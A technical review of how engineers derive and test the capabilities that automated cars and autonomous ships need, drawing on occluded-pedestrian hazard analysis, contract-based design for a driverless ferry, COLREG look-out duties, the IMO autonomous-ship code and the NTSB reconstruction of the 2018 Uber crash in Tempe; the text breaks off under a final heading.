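Switching from a lane change to emergency braking is one case of a general problem. The taxonomy gives each behaviour its own entry and exit conditions but does not specify which behaviour may follow which. With 21 behaviours, there are 21 × 20 = 420 possible changes from one to another. Many could never happen, but somebody has to decide which ones can and what the vehicle must do during them. The Torc engineers say that the published literature contains no formal specification of transitions between behaviours or between domains, such as from a motorway to a town, and they plan to work on one.

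Thorn and colleagues warned in 2018 that testing behaviours separately may be of limited use in assessing whether an ADS is safe. They suggested joining scenarios into longer tests. A tester could, for example, have the vehicle follow a slow lorry, begin to overtake, and then brake when another car closes the gap. This would test the transitions between behaviours without a complete specification of them, though the tester would still have to think of the right sequence.

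### Perception in a single line

The entry for lane change covers detection in one line, without a range or an error rate, but engineers can derive such figures from the rest of the entry. Suppose the minimum time to collision is 2.4 seconds, the lane change takes 4 seconds, and a car is approaching from behind 15 m/s faster. That car will gain 4 × 15 = 60 metres during the lane change and must still be 2.4 × 15 = 36 metres away when it ends. The vehicle therefore has to detect the car at least 96 metres behind, in the rain and in the dark. A team could place this lower-level capability, which the list does not state, in a capability graph and test it separately.

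Passing the lane-change test is not enough to show that the vehicle has this capability. Because the metrics are black-box, a vehicle that never detected the car behind could still pass if that car happened to be far enough away. The taxonomy's docking metrics include one based on internal data, the error rate in the vehicle's distance measurements, and testers could apply the same metric to lane changes.

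Another American study of scenarios, by Rao and colleagues, also excluded perception, because describing everything that affects a sensor, such as the colour and reflectivity of each object, was too complex. Their scenarios record whether lane markings exist but not whether they are faded. They note that developers can test perception separately from planning and control. The perception team then still needs to know what the planned manoeuvre requires, such as the 96 metres in the example.

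Standards for testing perception are still incomplete. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025), a European review, counted 341 published standards on connected and automated driving by March 2025, but still called for a standard way to assess perception performance and for methods to demonstrate that validation is complete. An ISO working group on sensors is preparing test methods for lidar and radar, which will help engineers compare components rather than whole vehicles. The taxonomy's entry for pedestrians and cyclists, "Crosswalk / VRU Avoidance", lists only a domain, a control axis and the word "Safety".

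## A pedestrian hidden between parked cars: how hazard analysis finds a capability the list lacks

AVSC's list of competencies includes "responding to vulnerable road users", such as pedestrians and cyclists. A car that brakes for every pedestrian its sensors detect could still hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van, even though it seems to have this competency. Nolte and colleagues used this situation in 2025 to show how a hazard analysis can reveal a capability that a list leaves out. Nolte's co-authors included engineers from MAN, Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Infineon, but the case is hypothetical and does not describe any company's product.

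### From the hazard to the missing capability

An automated car is driving along a straight city street with one lane in each direction and a parking lane at the side. A pedestrian between two parked vehicles is about to step into the car's path. The developers must ensure that the car obeys the traffic code and causes less risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions.

The analysts start with the hazard, injury to a vulnerable road user, and work out how the car would cause it, which is by following its lane too fast to brake in time. From this they derive the safety goal that "collisions with vulnerable road users must be prevented". So far, they have not needed to know which sensors or software the car uses.

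They then ask why a car without any faults might behave like this. It might not be able to predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The underlying cause is a specification insufficiency. The ODD includes pedestrians and parked vehicles, but nobody has specified that parked vehicles create occluded areas, which the sensors cannot see into, or that these areas can contain pedestrians.

Nolte and colleagues correct this by adding occluded areas to the specification of the car's world model, its internal picture of its surroundings, and by extending the competency to include responding to *occluded* vulnerable road users. If machine-learning models handle perception and decisions, the training data must also contain labelled occluded areas.

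Ordinary pedestrian labels would not be enough, because people who label images mark the pedestrians they can see, and a fully hidden child is not in the image. But they can mark the space behind the van, so that the model learns to recognise a place where someone might be. If the engineers instead calculated the hidden space from lidar measurements, they would need a requirement for that calculation rather than for the training data.

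The gap is harder to find than the example suggests, because the scenario already contains the hidden pedestrian. Three of the paper's authors had also published a study of the same situation two years earlier. An analyst who began with "a car passes parked vehicles" would have to think of someone stepping out. The example clearly shows how to turn a known danger into a requirement for training data, but it offers less guidance on discovering unknown dangers.

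### From sight distance to a speed limit

The extended competency still lacks a required level of performance. The earlier study, *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023), provides a way to calculate one. It assumes that every occluded area large enough to hide a person contains someone who intends to cross. The car must then be able to stop before it reaches the point where that person could step out.

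A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers during its reaction time plus its braking distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the deceleration and *s* the distance to the point where the person could appear, the car can stop in time if *vt* + *v*²/2*a* is less than *s*. Solving for the speed gives:

*v* < √(*t*²*a*² + 2*as*) − *ta*

The following illustrative speeds use the study's example values of 1 second for the reaction time and 6.5 m/s² for the deceleration. The last column instead uses a deceleration of 1 m/s², because Graubohm and colleagues note that cars may brake even less effectively than this in winter.

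| Distance to the hidden gap | Highest speed with normal grip | Highest speed on a wintry road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | about 51 km/h | about 25 km/h |
| 20 m | about 39 km/h | about 19 km/h |
| 10 m | about 24 km/h | about 13 km/h |
| 5 m | about 14 km/h | about 8 km/h |

A tester can now fail a car for lacking the capability, for example if it is still travelling at 35 km/h when it is 10 metres from a gap that could hide a pedestrian.

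The car does not always have to slow down, because a pedestrian hidden far from its path may not reach it in time. At 30 km/h, the car needs about 13.7 metres to stop, and without braking it would cover that distance in 1.64 seconds. A pedestrian walking at the study's example speed of 1.6 m/s covers about 2.6 metres in that time. If the hidden space is further than that from the car's path, the car either has room to stop or will have passed before the pedestrian reaches its path. The competency therefore implies the capability to choose a path well away from parked vehicles, and the capability to slow down when the street is too narrow for that.

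Graubohm and colleagues simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic forced the car to pass just 0.325 metres from three parked motorhomes. A car that ignored the hidden areas took 16.8 seconds to drive the route. A car that accounted for them using the example values took 29.1 seconds and slowed to less than walking pace at each gap. With extremely pessimistic values, such as those for a pedestrian sprinting out onto black ice, it took 76 seconds.

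Even the slow car would not avoid every collision. A child can run at twice the 5 km/h pedestrian speed used in standard tests, someone can climb out of a parked vehicle, and a pedestrian can run into the side of a car that has stopped. The safety goal of preventing all collisions is therefore unattainable if taken literally. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone which of these collisions a car may fail to avoid, and call for a public debate. Hazard analysis can identify the capability, but engineers cannot set its required performance until someone decides how much risk is acceptable.

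Industry has not settled this either. Mobileye, which makes driving technology, has published formal rules for when an automated car is not responsible for a crash. The company calls it "too defensive" to assume that a person could run out from behind any obstacle. But one of its conditions for avoiding responsibility is that the car moves more slowly, on average, than the pedestrian from the moment the pedestrian appears until the collision. According to Graubohm and colleagues, meeting this condition may require driving below 10 km/h near hidden areas.

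Existing tests mostly measure how well a car responds after a pedestrian appears. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has a test in which a child dummy emerges from behind a large parked vehicle while the car approaches at a set speed. A car can pass by braking hard once the dummy appears, even if it lacks the ability to slow down beforehand. If an automated car did slow down beforehand, the dummy might cross before the car arrived unless the testers adjusted the dummy's timing.

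### Behaviour before technology

The speed calculation also affects the choice of sensors. A wide-angle sensor at the front corner of the car can see past a parked vehicle sooner than one on the roof or behind the windscreen, so the car does not have to slow down as much. Engineers who fix the sensor positions before this analysis might find that their car can pass large parked vehicles only very slowly.

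Nolte and colleagues argue more generally that developers should identify capabilities at the level of behaviour before they choose a technology. Driving too fast past a hidden pedestrian could result from an electrical fault, a sensor's limits, a poorly trained model or an incomplete specification. One analysis of the behaviour can therefore be a common starting point for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and engineers can investigate the separate causes afterwards. The argument is persuasive here because a hand-written program with the same specification would also hit the child. A team that began by listing the ways a neural network can fail might concentrate on missed detections and never consider a person no detector could have seen.

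ISO/PAS 8800 starts later in the process. It requires a completed safety analysis of the vehicle and assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard also recommends deriving AI safety requirements partly from the safety requirements already allocated to the AI system.

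The gap between the two levels is clear in two sample claims that *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes from an earlier safety case template. One is that the vehicle will average at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

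Salay and colleagues propose connecting such claims by pairing a driving situation with the pattern of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle in several successive images. Engineers then set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur and how often a crash follows. This measure is more useful than overall accuracy because missing a distant vehicle may do no harm.

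However, the method counts an error only when a component's output differs from the correct result of its task. If the task is to detect visible pedestrians, a detector that reports an empty gap is correct even when a child is standing behind the van. The method would count missing the child as an error only if someone redefined the task to include occluded areas.

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, use the broader concept of a "hazardous internal system state", in which the car's model of the world differs significantly from reality. This would cover the case of the hidden child. But they use their method, a HAZOP for perception, to find causes of hazards that a vehicle-level analysis has already identified. Both methods therefore work best after the kind of analysis that Nolte and colleagues recommend.

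A way to calculate how well the AI component must perform is still missing. Nolte and colleagues require labelled occluded areas but do not say how reliably the model must recognise them. They describe their approach as a starting point.

### Deriving behaviour from traffic law

To judge whether a car's behaviour is adequate, engineers also need to know what the law and the public expect of it. Nolte and Maurer (2025) point out in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention stakeholders' needs. Salem and colleagues developed a method that starts from those needs and tried it on the German rule for pedestrian crossings.

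The method uses ontologies, which describe things and their relations formally so that software can reason about them. One ontology describes the road, the signs and the people. Another links facts about a scene to the manoeuvres the car should perform and to the laws that justify them.

Before writing any rules for the software, the team analysed the law in the four steps that German lawyers typically use to assess a case:

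1. The premise asks which duties the driver has in the scenario.
2. The definition sets out the relevant law. Drivers must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing, and certain lines on the road are necessary to mark one.
3. The subsumption applies the law to the scenario. The lines are there and a pedestrian is nearby.
4. The result is that the driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

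The rule does not define how a driver should recognise that someone intends to cross. The team assumed that anyone near the crossing intended to cross, and recorded the assumption. In the first scenario, the pedestrian was at the crossing and the software correctly inferred that the car should stop. In the second, the pedestrian crossed the road between the car and the crossing. Under the rules, this pedestrian was not near the crossing, so the software inferred that the car should continue at its desired speed, which would have led to a collision.

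Salem and colleagues could trace the error to the assumption because they had recorded it. They removed the condition about the pedestrian's exact position, and German court decisions suggest that this was legally sensible. But the car would now stop for everyone standing on the pavement near a crossing, so the next version would need more information, such as the person's posture.

The software can check whether the rules contradict each other, but the original rules were consistent too, so this check could not reveal their mistake. People found it by comparing the result with what they expected. The method also does not produce a list of capabilities. Salem and colleagues say that a specification of behaviour should help engineers identify the capabilities a vehicle needs, but they leave this to future work. Engineers can do some of it by hand, since a rule that mentions posture implies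 that the vehicle must be able to perceive posture.

Applying the method to the parked cars would expose another assumption, about whether the hidden pedestrian is an adult or a child. Graubohm and colleagues explain that German drivers may generally trust adults, but not children, to obey traffic law. A car's sensors cannot distinguish the two behind a van, so the developers would have to record which they had assumed.

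### Capabilities without separate modules

A requirement to recognise occluded areas is easiest to apply when engineers can assign it to a specific part of the software. In an end-to-end driving system, developers train the software as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end system. A modular system has separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, which developers train together, while a monolithic system is a single model without these divisions. A monolithic system therefore has no pedestrian detector to which engineers could assign the requirement.

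Wasson's definition of a capability still applies, because it does not depend on how the system is divided into parts. The speed limits for hidden gaps apply to any car, and testers can check whether a car obeys them by measuring its speed and position from outside. They can also test the brakes separately.

It is difficult to tell whether the model can recognise an occluded area, a lower-level capability that a capability graph would place beneath the competency. The model might slow down because the van hides part of the pavement, or because drivers in its training data happened to slow down near vans. Testers could distinguish these explanations by replacing the van with a vehicle low enough to see over and changing nothing else. If the car slowed just as much, it would probably be responding to something other than the hidden space. In a monolithic system, it therefore makes sense to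 define a lower-level capability by how the car responds to such controlled changes.

Developers already test broader capabilities by observing how a system drives. Bench2Drive runs end-to-end models on 220 routes built around unusual situations, in a simulator that reacts to their driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls it the default benchmark for this kind of testing. It scores five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and responding to traffic signs (*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, 2026).

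Developers can also improve these skills selectively. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds components that score possible speeds for dangers such as collisions and running a stop sign. Adding them to one existing model, UniAD, raised its emergency-braking score by 46.7 percentage points and its traffic-sign score from 14.21% to 55.26%.

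But good scores on five skills can hide a missing capability, as AVSC's entry for vulnerable road users did. *Safe2Drive* (2026) adds 100 scenarios with road works, jaywalking pedestrians and road users hidden from view. Two leading models had much lower driving scores on these scenarios than on Bench2Drive, with LEAD falling from 94.70 to 39.95 and SimLingo from 85.07 to 41.00. The models sometimes braked late for pedestrians or not at all, even though the training set included the simulated towns. The scores combine all three kinds of scenario, so they do not show how much of the drop came from hidden pedestrians.

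Another approach is to ask the model questions. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests 15 vision-language models, which process both images and text, on perception, memory across views and time, and reasoning about what will happen next. It then has the same models drive in 100 simulated scenarios. Perception scores had a rank correlation of 0.664 with driving performance, compared with 0.596 for memory and 0.418 for reasoning.

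These correlations do not establish that driving depends on the lower-level capabilities. A model might answer correctly that a van could hide a child and still not use that knowledge when it drives. Training provides somewhat better evidence. Training one model on its weakest perception tasks raised its driving score from 0.9 to 4.9, and training it on weak tasks of all three kinds raised the score to 8.0. All of these scores are low, and even the best of the 15 models reached only 12.6.

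Training the model to judge where objects were relative to each other raised its score on that task by 61.2 points but lowered its score for predicting what other road users would do by 17.7 points. A team that improves one capability of a learned system therefore has to test the others again.

Hazard analysis has also had to adapt, because STPA normally treats the whole learned model as a single controller. Kou and colleagues extend it to the modules inside the model and to the stages of development, from choosing scenes and preparing data to training, verification and deployment. An analyst could then identify leaving parked vans out of the training scenes as an unsafe action by the developers. This would also help with a monolithic system, but Kou and colleagues studied only a modular one, a Level 3 motorway feature.

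*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses SimLingo from the outside. SimLingo can follow spoken-style instructions as well as drive, so the paper combines five of its functions with nine scenarios, such as overtaking and reversing. One function is rejecting dangerous instructions, for example an order to reverse without first checking that it is safe. A human taxi driver would refuse such an order without being told to. But the nine scenarios mainly describe what the car is doing, and none mentions parked vehicles or hidden pedestrians, so analysts would have to add those separately.

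*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the public evidence for end-to-end systems still consists mostly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical systems will need a separate mechanism to monitor or constrain the learned planner. That mechanism could use the speed formula to slow the car, whatever speed the planner proposed. But the formula requires the distance to each hidden gap, so the engineers would still have to build and test a component that recognises occluded areas.

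## An autonomous ferry: finding what each part needs from the others

Most autonomous vessels coming to market have separate parts to which engineers can assign capabilities, unlike some learned driving systems. One part perceives the surroundings, another plans the movement and a third carries it out. Different companies may supply these parts, so one supplier can rely on a capability that another never agreed to provide. Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, describe a way to find such gaps and apply it to a driverless passenger ferry. Most of the team work for DNV, which certifies ships.

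### Assumptions and guarantees

In contract-based design, engineers write a contract for each component. Each contract has a guarantee, which describes what the component will do, and assumptions, which describe what must be true outside the component for the guarantee to hold. For example, the guarantee for the ferry's positioning system is that it will bring the ferry to the ordered position and speed, and the assumption is that it receives an order.

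The engineers then compare the contracts to check that another component, a person or the surroundings will satisfy each assumption in full. An unmet assumption points to an implied capability, which the system needs but no contract guarantees. A capability graph would show that planning depends on perception, but a contract also records what perception has to deliver.

In *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023), Torben, Smogeli and colleagues wrote contracts in the notation of Z3, a theorem-proving program, so that software could compare them. The ferry study's contracts are in ordinary language, which more people can read, but someone has to compare them by hand.

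### From one responsibility to four assumptions

The team began with the ferry as a whole. After analysing its surroundings, its stakeholders and the possible losses, they made it responsible for keeping a minimum distance from any obstacle. It does this by changing its speed along a fixed crossing path.

They then asked which component decides how to fulfil that responsibility. On this ferry it is the motion planner, which inherits the ferry's guarantee. The planner acts by sending target positions and speeds to the positioning system, and it relies on a situational awareness component for the locations of the ferry and the obstacles.

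Next, the team looked for ways the planner could cause a collision. It might send no order, or it might order the wrong speed, position or heading. For each case, they looked for causes in four places: the instructions the planner receives, the planner itself, the information it receives about the world, and the positioning system's ability to carry out the order. Faults inside the planner need a separate analysis. The other causes became assumptions in the planner's contract.

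| What the planner assumes | Who or what guarantees it |
|---|---|
| Its settings include a valid route and a safe minimum distance | The person or system responsible for the ferry |
| It receives sufficiently accurate data on all obstacles | Situational awareness, though its guarantee omits the word "all" |
| It receives sufficiently accurate data on the ferry's own position and movement | Situational awareness |
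| The ferry moves as ordered, with sufficient accuracy | The positioning system |

### The missing word "all"

The guarantee in the second row is weaker than the planner's assumption. If the situational awareness component reports three boats accurately but misses a swimmer, it fulfils its guarantee as written, but the planner's assumption is false. The ferry needs to be able to detect every obstacle, and no contract guarantees this. Glomsrud and colleagues do not comment on the difference, which may be a drafting error. Adding "all" to the guarantee would make the contracts match, but no real sensor could meet it. The engineers would have to agree on the smallest object that matters, the distance at which the ferry must detect it and how often it may miss one.

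They would also have to agree on a figure for accuracy, which the contracts don't specify. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the ferry travels at 2.5 m/s and slows at only 0.25 m/s² because passengers may be standing, so it takes 10 seconds to stop. If the situational awareness component's estimates can be off by 2 metres for a kayak's position and 0.3 m/s for its speed, its prediction of the kayak's position 10 seconds ahead may be off by 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 metres. The positioning system may add another metre of error. The planner therefore has to aim for a distance of 16 metres to keep the ferry 10 metres from the kayak.

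Suppose that rain increases the two perception errors to 4 metres and 0.5 m/s. The prediction may be wrong by 9 metres. If the planner still aims for a gap of 16 metres, the ferry could come within 6 metres of the kayak. Halving the ferry's speed would reduce the prediction error only to 6.5 metres. The engineers could improve the sensors, increase the planner's margin or keep the ferry at the quay in heavy rain. They will know they have to choose only if the contract contains numbers.

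The situational awareness component also makes assumptions about the properties and behaviour of obstacles at the ferry's location. No contract guarantees these assumptions, because swimmers and kayakers are not part of the system. Somebody therefore has to find out who uses the crossing and update the assumptions when that changes, for instance when a nearby shop starts hiring out paddleboards. The ferry may also need to recognise when an object does not fit the assumptions.

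Even the ferry's main guarantee, that it will keep its distance from other boats, depends on how those boats behave. Because the ferry can change only its speed, it cannot keep its distance from a motorboat that steers straight at it. Either the contract must assume that other boats will keep clear, or the ferry must be able to leave its path. Glomsrud and colleagues left the ferry's assumptions about its environment to later rounds of analysis.

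### What the simulations still have to test

Glomsrud and colleagues chose simulation as the main evidence that the planner fulfils its contract. They report no test results, but they discuss how a contract could shape the tests. Its assumptions would determine which conditions to simulate and how accurate the simulated components must be, and its guarantee would determine what counts as a pass. With the invented figures above, testers would give the planner positions wrong by up to 2 metres and fail it if the ferry came within 10 metres of the kayak.

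Tools for running such tests already exist. In *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (2020), Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues built a prototype that generates scenarios and automatically assesses how well a vessel follows the collision regulations. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) proposes writing requirements in a formal logic so that a computer can evaluate each run against them.

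A simulation built from the planner's assumptions would supply data on every obstacle, so it would not reveal that the component that detects obstacles isn't guaranteed to report them all. The planner could pass every test and then go to sea with a component that misses swimmers. The engineers have to test that component separately against the same agreed figures.

### Unsafe orders in a control loop

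The ferry team borrowed its method of searching for dangerous orders from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. In a control loop, a controller gives orders to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on its picture of the process, so even a controller without faults can give a dangerous order if that picture is wrong.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) summarises STPA in four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions and work out what could cause them. It also cites a literature review of hazard analysis for automated ships, in which STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between the ship and its remote operators.

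Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues from the University of Southampton and the defence company Thales studied a seabed survey mission in *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*. They used a version of STPA that also covers security. Underwater vehicles do the survey, a surface vehicle relays their data to a ship, and an aircraft observes from above. A central system plans the mission and sends the plans to ground control stations, which pass them on to the vehicles.

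The vehicles could not avoid collisions by themselves, so the central system had to be able to assign them to tasks, give them plans before the mission started and change those plans during it. Each vehicle also needed a plan to follow if it lost contact.

The team then asked what would happen if the controller issued each control action, failed to issue it, issued it out of sequence or issued it for the wrong length of time. The last question does not apply to generating a plan, which is a single event. The team derived a requirement from each of the other three.

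| "Generate plan" | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The plan leads through a no-go zone or a hazardous location | The system shall not approve such a plan or send it to the vehicles |
| Not issued | The mission cannot take place | A mission can start only when the system has generated and validated its plans |
| Issued out of sequence | Planning starts before the operator has finished setting the goals, which leaves the system in an indeterminate state | Planning can start only after all the goals are confirmed |

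To meet the first requirement, the ferry must be able to check a plan against a map of no-go zones. The check must include the legs between waypoints, because a straight line between two safe points can cross a no-go zone.

Looking for causes revealed a larger gap in the vehicles' capabilities. A vehicle might leave its planned route because an obstacle appears too suddenly for the central system to send a new plan. Dghaym and colleagues therefore require a vehicle to deviate from its plan to avoid a hazard, but they had started from the fact that the vehicles have no means of avoiding collisions. To meet the new requirement, a vehicle would have to detect the obstacle and choose a way around it, or a person watching its video would have to take over in time. Dghaym and colleagues do not resolve this, but they propose assessing the new requirements in the next round.

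### What the proofs check

To check that the requirements were consistent, the team wrote them in Event-B, a mathematical language for modelling systems. An Event-B model consists of variables and events that change them. An event can happen only when its conditions, called guards, are true. The model also has invariants, which must be true at all times. Software works out what the engineers must prove to show that no event can break an invariant. If a proof fails, the engineers have to look for a mistake in the model or a conflict between requirements.

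One early invariant dealt with capabilities directly:

(capabilities the tasks require) ⊆ (capabilities of the assigned vehicles)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left must also be in the set on the right. The team noticed that they could not maintain this invariant if vehicles were allowed to leave their tasks during a mission, so they made it a guard on starting the mission instead. That removes the conflict, but the condition no longer covers a vehicle that drops out after the mission starts. Somebody still has to decide how the mission continues without that vehicle's capabilities.

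The condition also pools the capabilities of all the vehicles. It would hold even if the aircraft were assigned to survey the seabed and the underwater vehicle to watch from above, because together they have every capability the two tasks require. A stricter condition would compare each task with the capabilities of the vehicles assigned to it. A proof would not reveal this weakness, because it shows only that the model satisfies the condition as written.

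The team modelled the no-go zone checker as separate from the planner, so engineers can replace the planning software without repeating the proof for the checker. The team also used proofs to check security. When they modelled plans sent without encryption, they could not prove that only the intended ground station would know the plans.

The team wrote the software by hand in Python from the models and tried it with vehicles from all three domains. The proofs do not cover mistakes made in translating the models into code. The method also requires expertise in formal modelling, and Dghaym and colleagues acknowledge that STPA produces no quantitative results.

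That matters most for components that use machine learning. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) argue that, for such components, STPA often lacks a way to turn its findings into verifiable requirements. They propose adding a specification of the training data. For a camera system that avoids collisions, it would cover object types, weather and label quality. Engineers would then know what they have to specify, although the worked example contains no figures either.

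### A proper look-out with nobody on the bridge

The collision regulations, a 1972 international convention known as COLREG, were written for ships with people on board. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions, so as to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The designers of a crewless ship need a definition of each phrase, though a competent officer on a conventional ship does not.

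| Part of the rule | Some capabilities it implies |
|---|---|
| By sight | Detecting small unlit boats as well as ships, reading the lights and shapes that show what a vessel is doing, and keeping the cameras clear of salt and spray |
| By hearing | Picking out a fog signal from wind and engine noise, recognising its pattern and judging its direction |
| By all available means | Combining radar, radio and other sources, and noticing when they disagree |
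| At all times | Detecting a blocked or failed sensor and having another way to keep watch |
| Full appraisal | Predicting where other vessels will go and recognising when the information is too poor to decide |

Each of these needs a level of performance. In fog, for example, a ship under power and moving through the water must sound a long blast at least every two minutes. If two ships are closing at 20 knots (37 km/h), they can come 1.2 kilometres nearer between blasts, so failing to hear one blast may matter.

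Appraising the risk also requires precision. Officers watch the compass bearing of an approaching ship, because a bearing that hardly changes suggests a collision course. Suppose a ship is closing at 20 knots and will pass half a nautical mile away. As its distance falls from three nautical miles to two, which takes about three minutes, its bearing changes by only about 5 degrees. A camera-based system would have to measure the bearing to within a degree or two while its own ship rolled and swung. A proper look-out therefore depends on estimating the ship's own motion, which the rule does not mention.

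Rule 2 is harder to break down. It holds people responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. One such precaution might be slowing down past small moored boats so that the ship's wash does not swamp them. Developers have no complete list of these precautions to turn into capabilities. In *On Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Torben, Smogeli and colleagues (2022) give formal specification of COLREG as one use of mathematical methods. Formal specification should work better for a rule about which of two ships gives way than for a reference to good seamanship.

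### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began studying how to regulate autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO announced the adoption of its first code for these ships in May 2026 (IMO, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July and will be voluntary for at least two years. The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a binding framework.

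IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* applies to cargo ships, so it would not cover the passenger ferry. It sets goals, then functional requirements, and in many places adds "expected performances". For navigation, the goal is to provide for safe navigation. One functional requirement is that the system should maintain "adequate situational awareness". The expected performances add that the system should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop.

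These correspond roughly to the top two levels of a capability graph. The navigation chapter gives no detection ranges or error rates and does not mention sight or hearing, but it requires ships to comply with COLREG, so a crewless ship still needs a proper look-out. Its developers have to work out the details and agree on the approval criteria with the country that registers the ship. IMO lists STPA among the methods developers can refer to for the risk assessment.

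The code is more specific about fire. A ship should be able to detect a fire, confirm it by independent means and locate it. On a conventional ship, an officer who hears an alarm can send somebody to look, so the fire chapter spells out part of what the crew used to do. The navigation chapter could have divided up the look-out's duties in the same way without prescribing any technology.

The code also requires every ship to have a human master, who may be ashore, and remote operators to have "ample time" and enough information to take over. To give them that time, the ship must detect that it is heading for trouble before it gets there. If the operators keep the look-out, the ship must also send them pictures and sound quickly enough to act on, and detect when the connection is getting worse.

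### Gaps outside the diagram

Contracts and STPA, like a search based on a capability graph, offer little help with things that nobody has included in the model. For example, in the text of the ferry study, Glomsrud and colleagues write that the planner relies on somebody to set the route, the safe speed and the safe distance correctly, but the contracts on both sides include only the route and the distance. The assumption and the guarantee match, but nobody guarantees a safe speed unless a "valid route" is meant to include it.

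Electrical power is also missing from the ferry's contracts, even though the method has a category for components that supply resources to others. The study analysed only one responsibility in depth, and later rounds may well add power, but comparing the existing contracts would not reveal the omission.

The Southampton team had a similar experience with its early model, which left out the ground control stations and assumed that the central system and the vehicles always had the same information. In that model, a vehicle could never follow an outdated plan, so no proof could reveal the danger of one doing so. The team could analyse that danger only after adding the stations and the messages that pass through them.

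Both methods are still worth using because they require engineers to state dependencies that only one supplier might otherwise know about. To find what the model lacks, the engineers could start by comparing it with Rule 5. The ferry's contracts describe an obstacle by its position, speed, heading, course and dimensions. An engineer who checked them against the rule's words "by sight and hearing" would see that they don't require any part of the ferry to detect sound.

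## Three road incidents in which a needed capability was missing or incomplete

An engineer can compare a ferry's contracts with Rule 5 and find a missing capability before anyone is in danger. Uber, Cruise and Waymo each learned of a missing or incomplete capability from what their cars did on public roads.

Under ISO 21448, a capability gap is a specification insufficiency if nobody specified the capability and a performance insufficiency if the car performs it badly. The kind of gap affects how to fix it. More training images may help a detector that overlooks pedestrians, but they will not help software whose rules assume that people cross only at crosswalks. Companies rarely publish their specifications, so outsiders usually have to infer the kind of gap from the car's behaviour and the company's later changes.

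### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software never recognised as one

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

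The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
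| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

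The car detected the pedestrian early but could not tell what she was. The software had a "pedestrian" class, so Uber had specified the capability to recognise pedestrians, but the car performed it badly and never classified her as one.

The software's prediction of her path went wrong for a different reason. For many objects, the software combined previous positions with a goal that depended on the object's class. For instance, it usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. But it discarded the previous positions whenever the class changed, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It therefore kept losing its record of the woman's movement, although at a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s she would have covered nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, almost the width of two lanes.

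Briefly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross. Away from a crosswalk, it assigned pedestrians no explicit goal, and it could predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. Uber had therefore only partly specified the capability to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, which depended on a classification that could change several times in a few seconds. The NTSB found that the company "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of such limitations.

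### One second without braking

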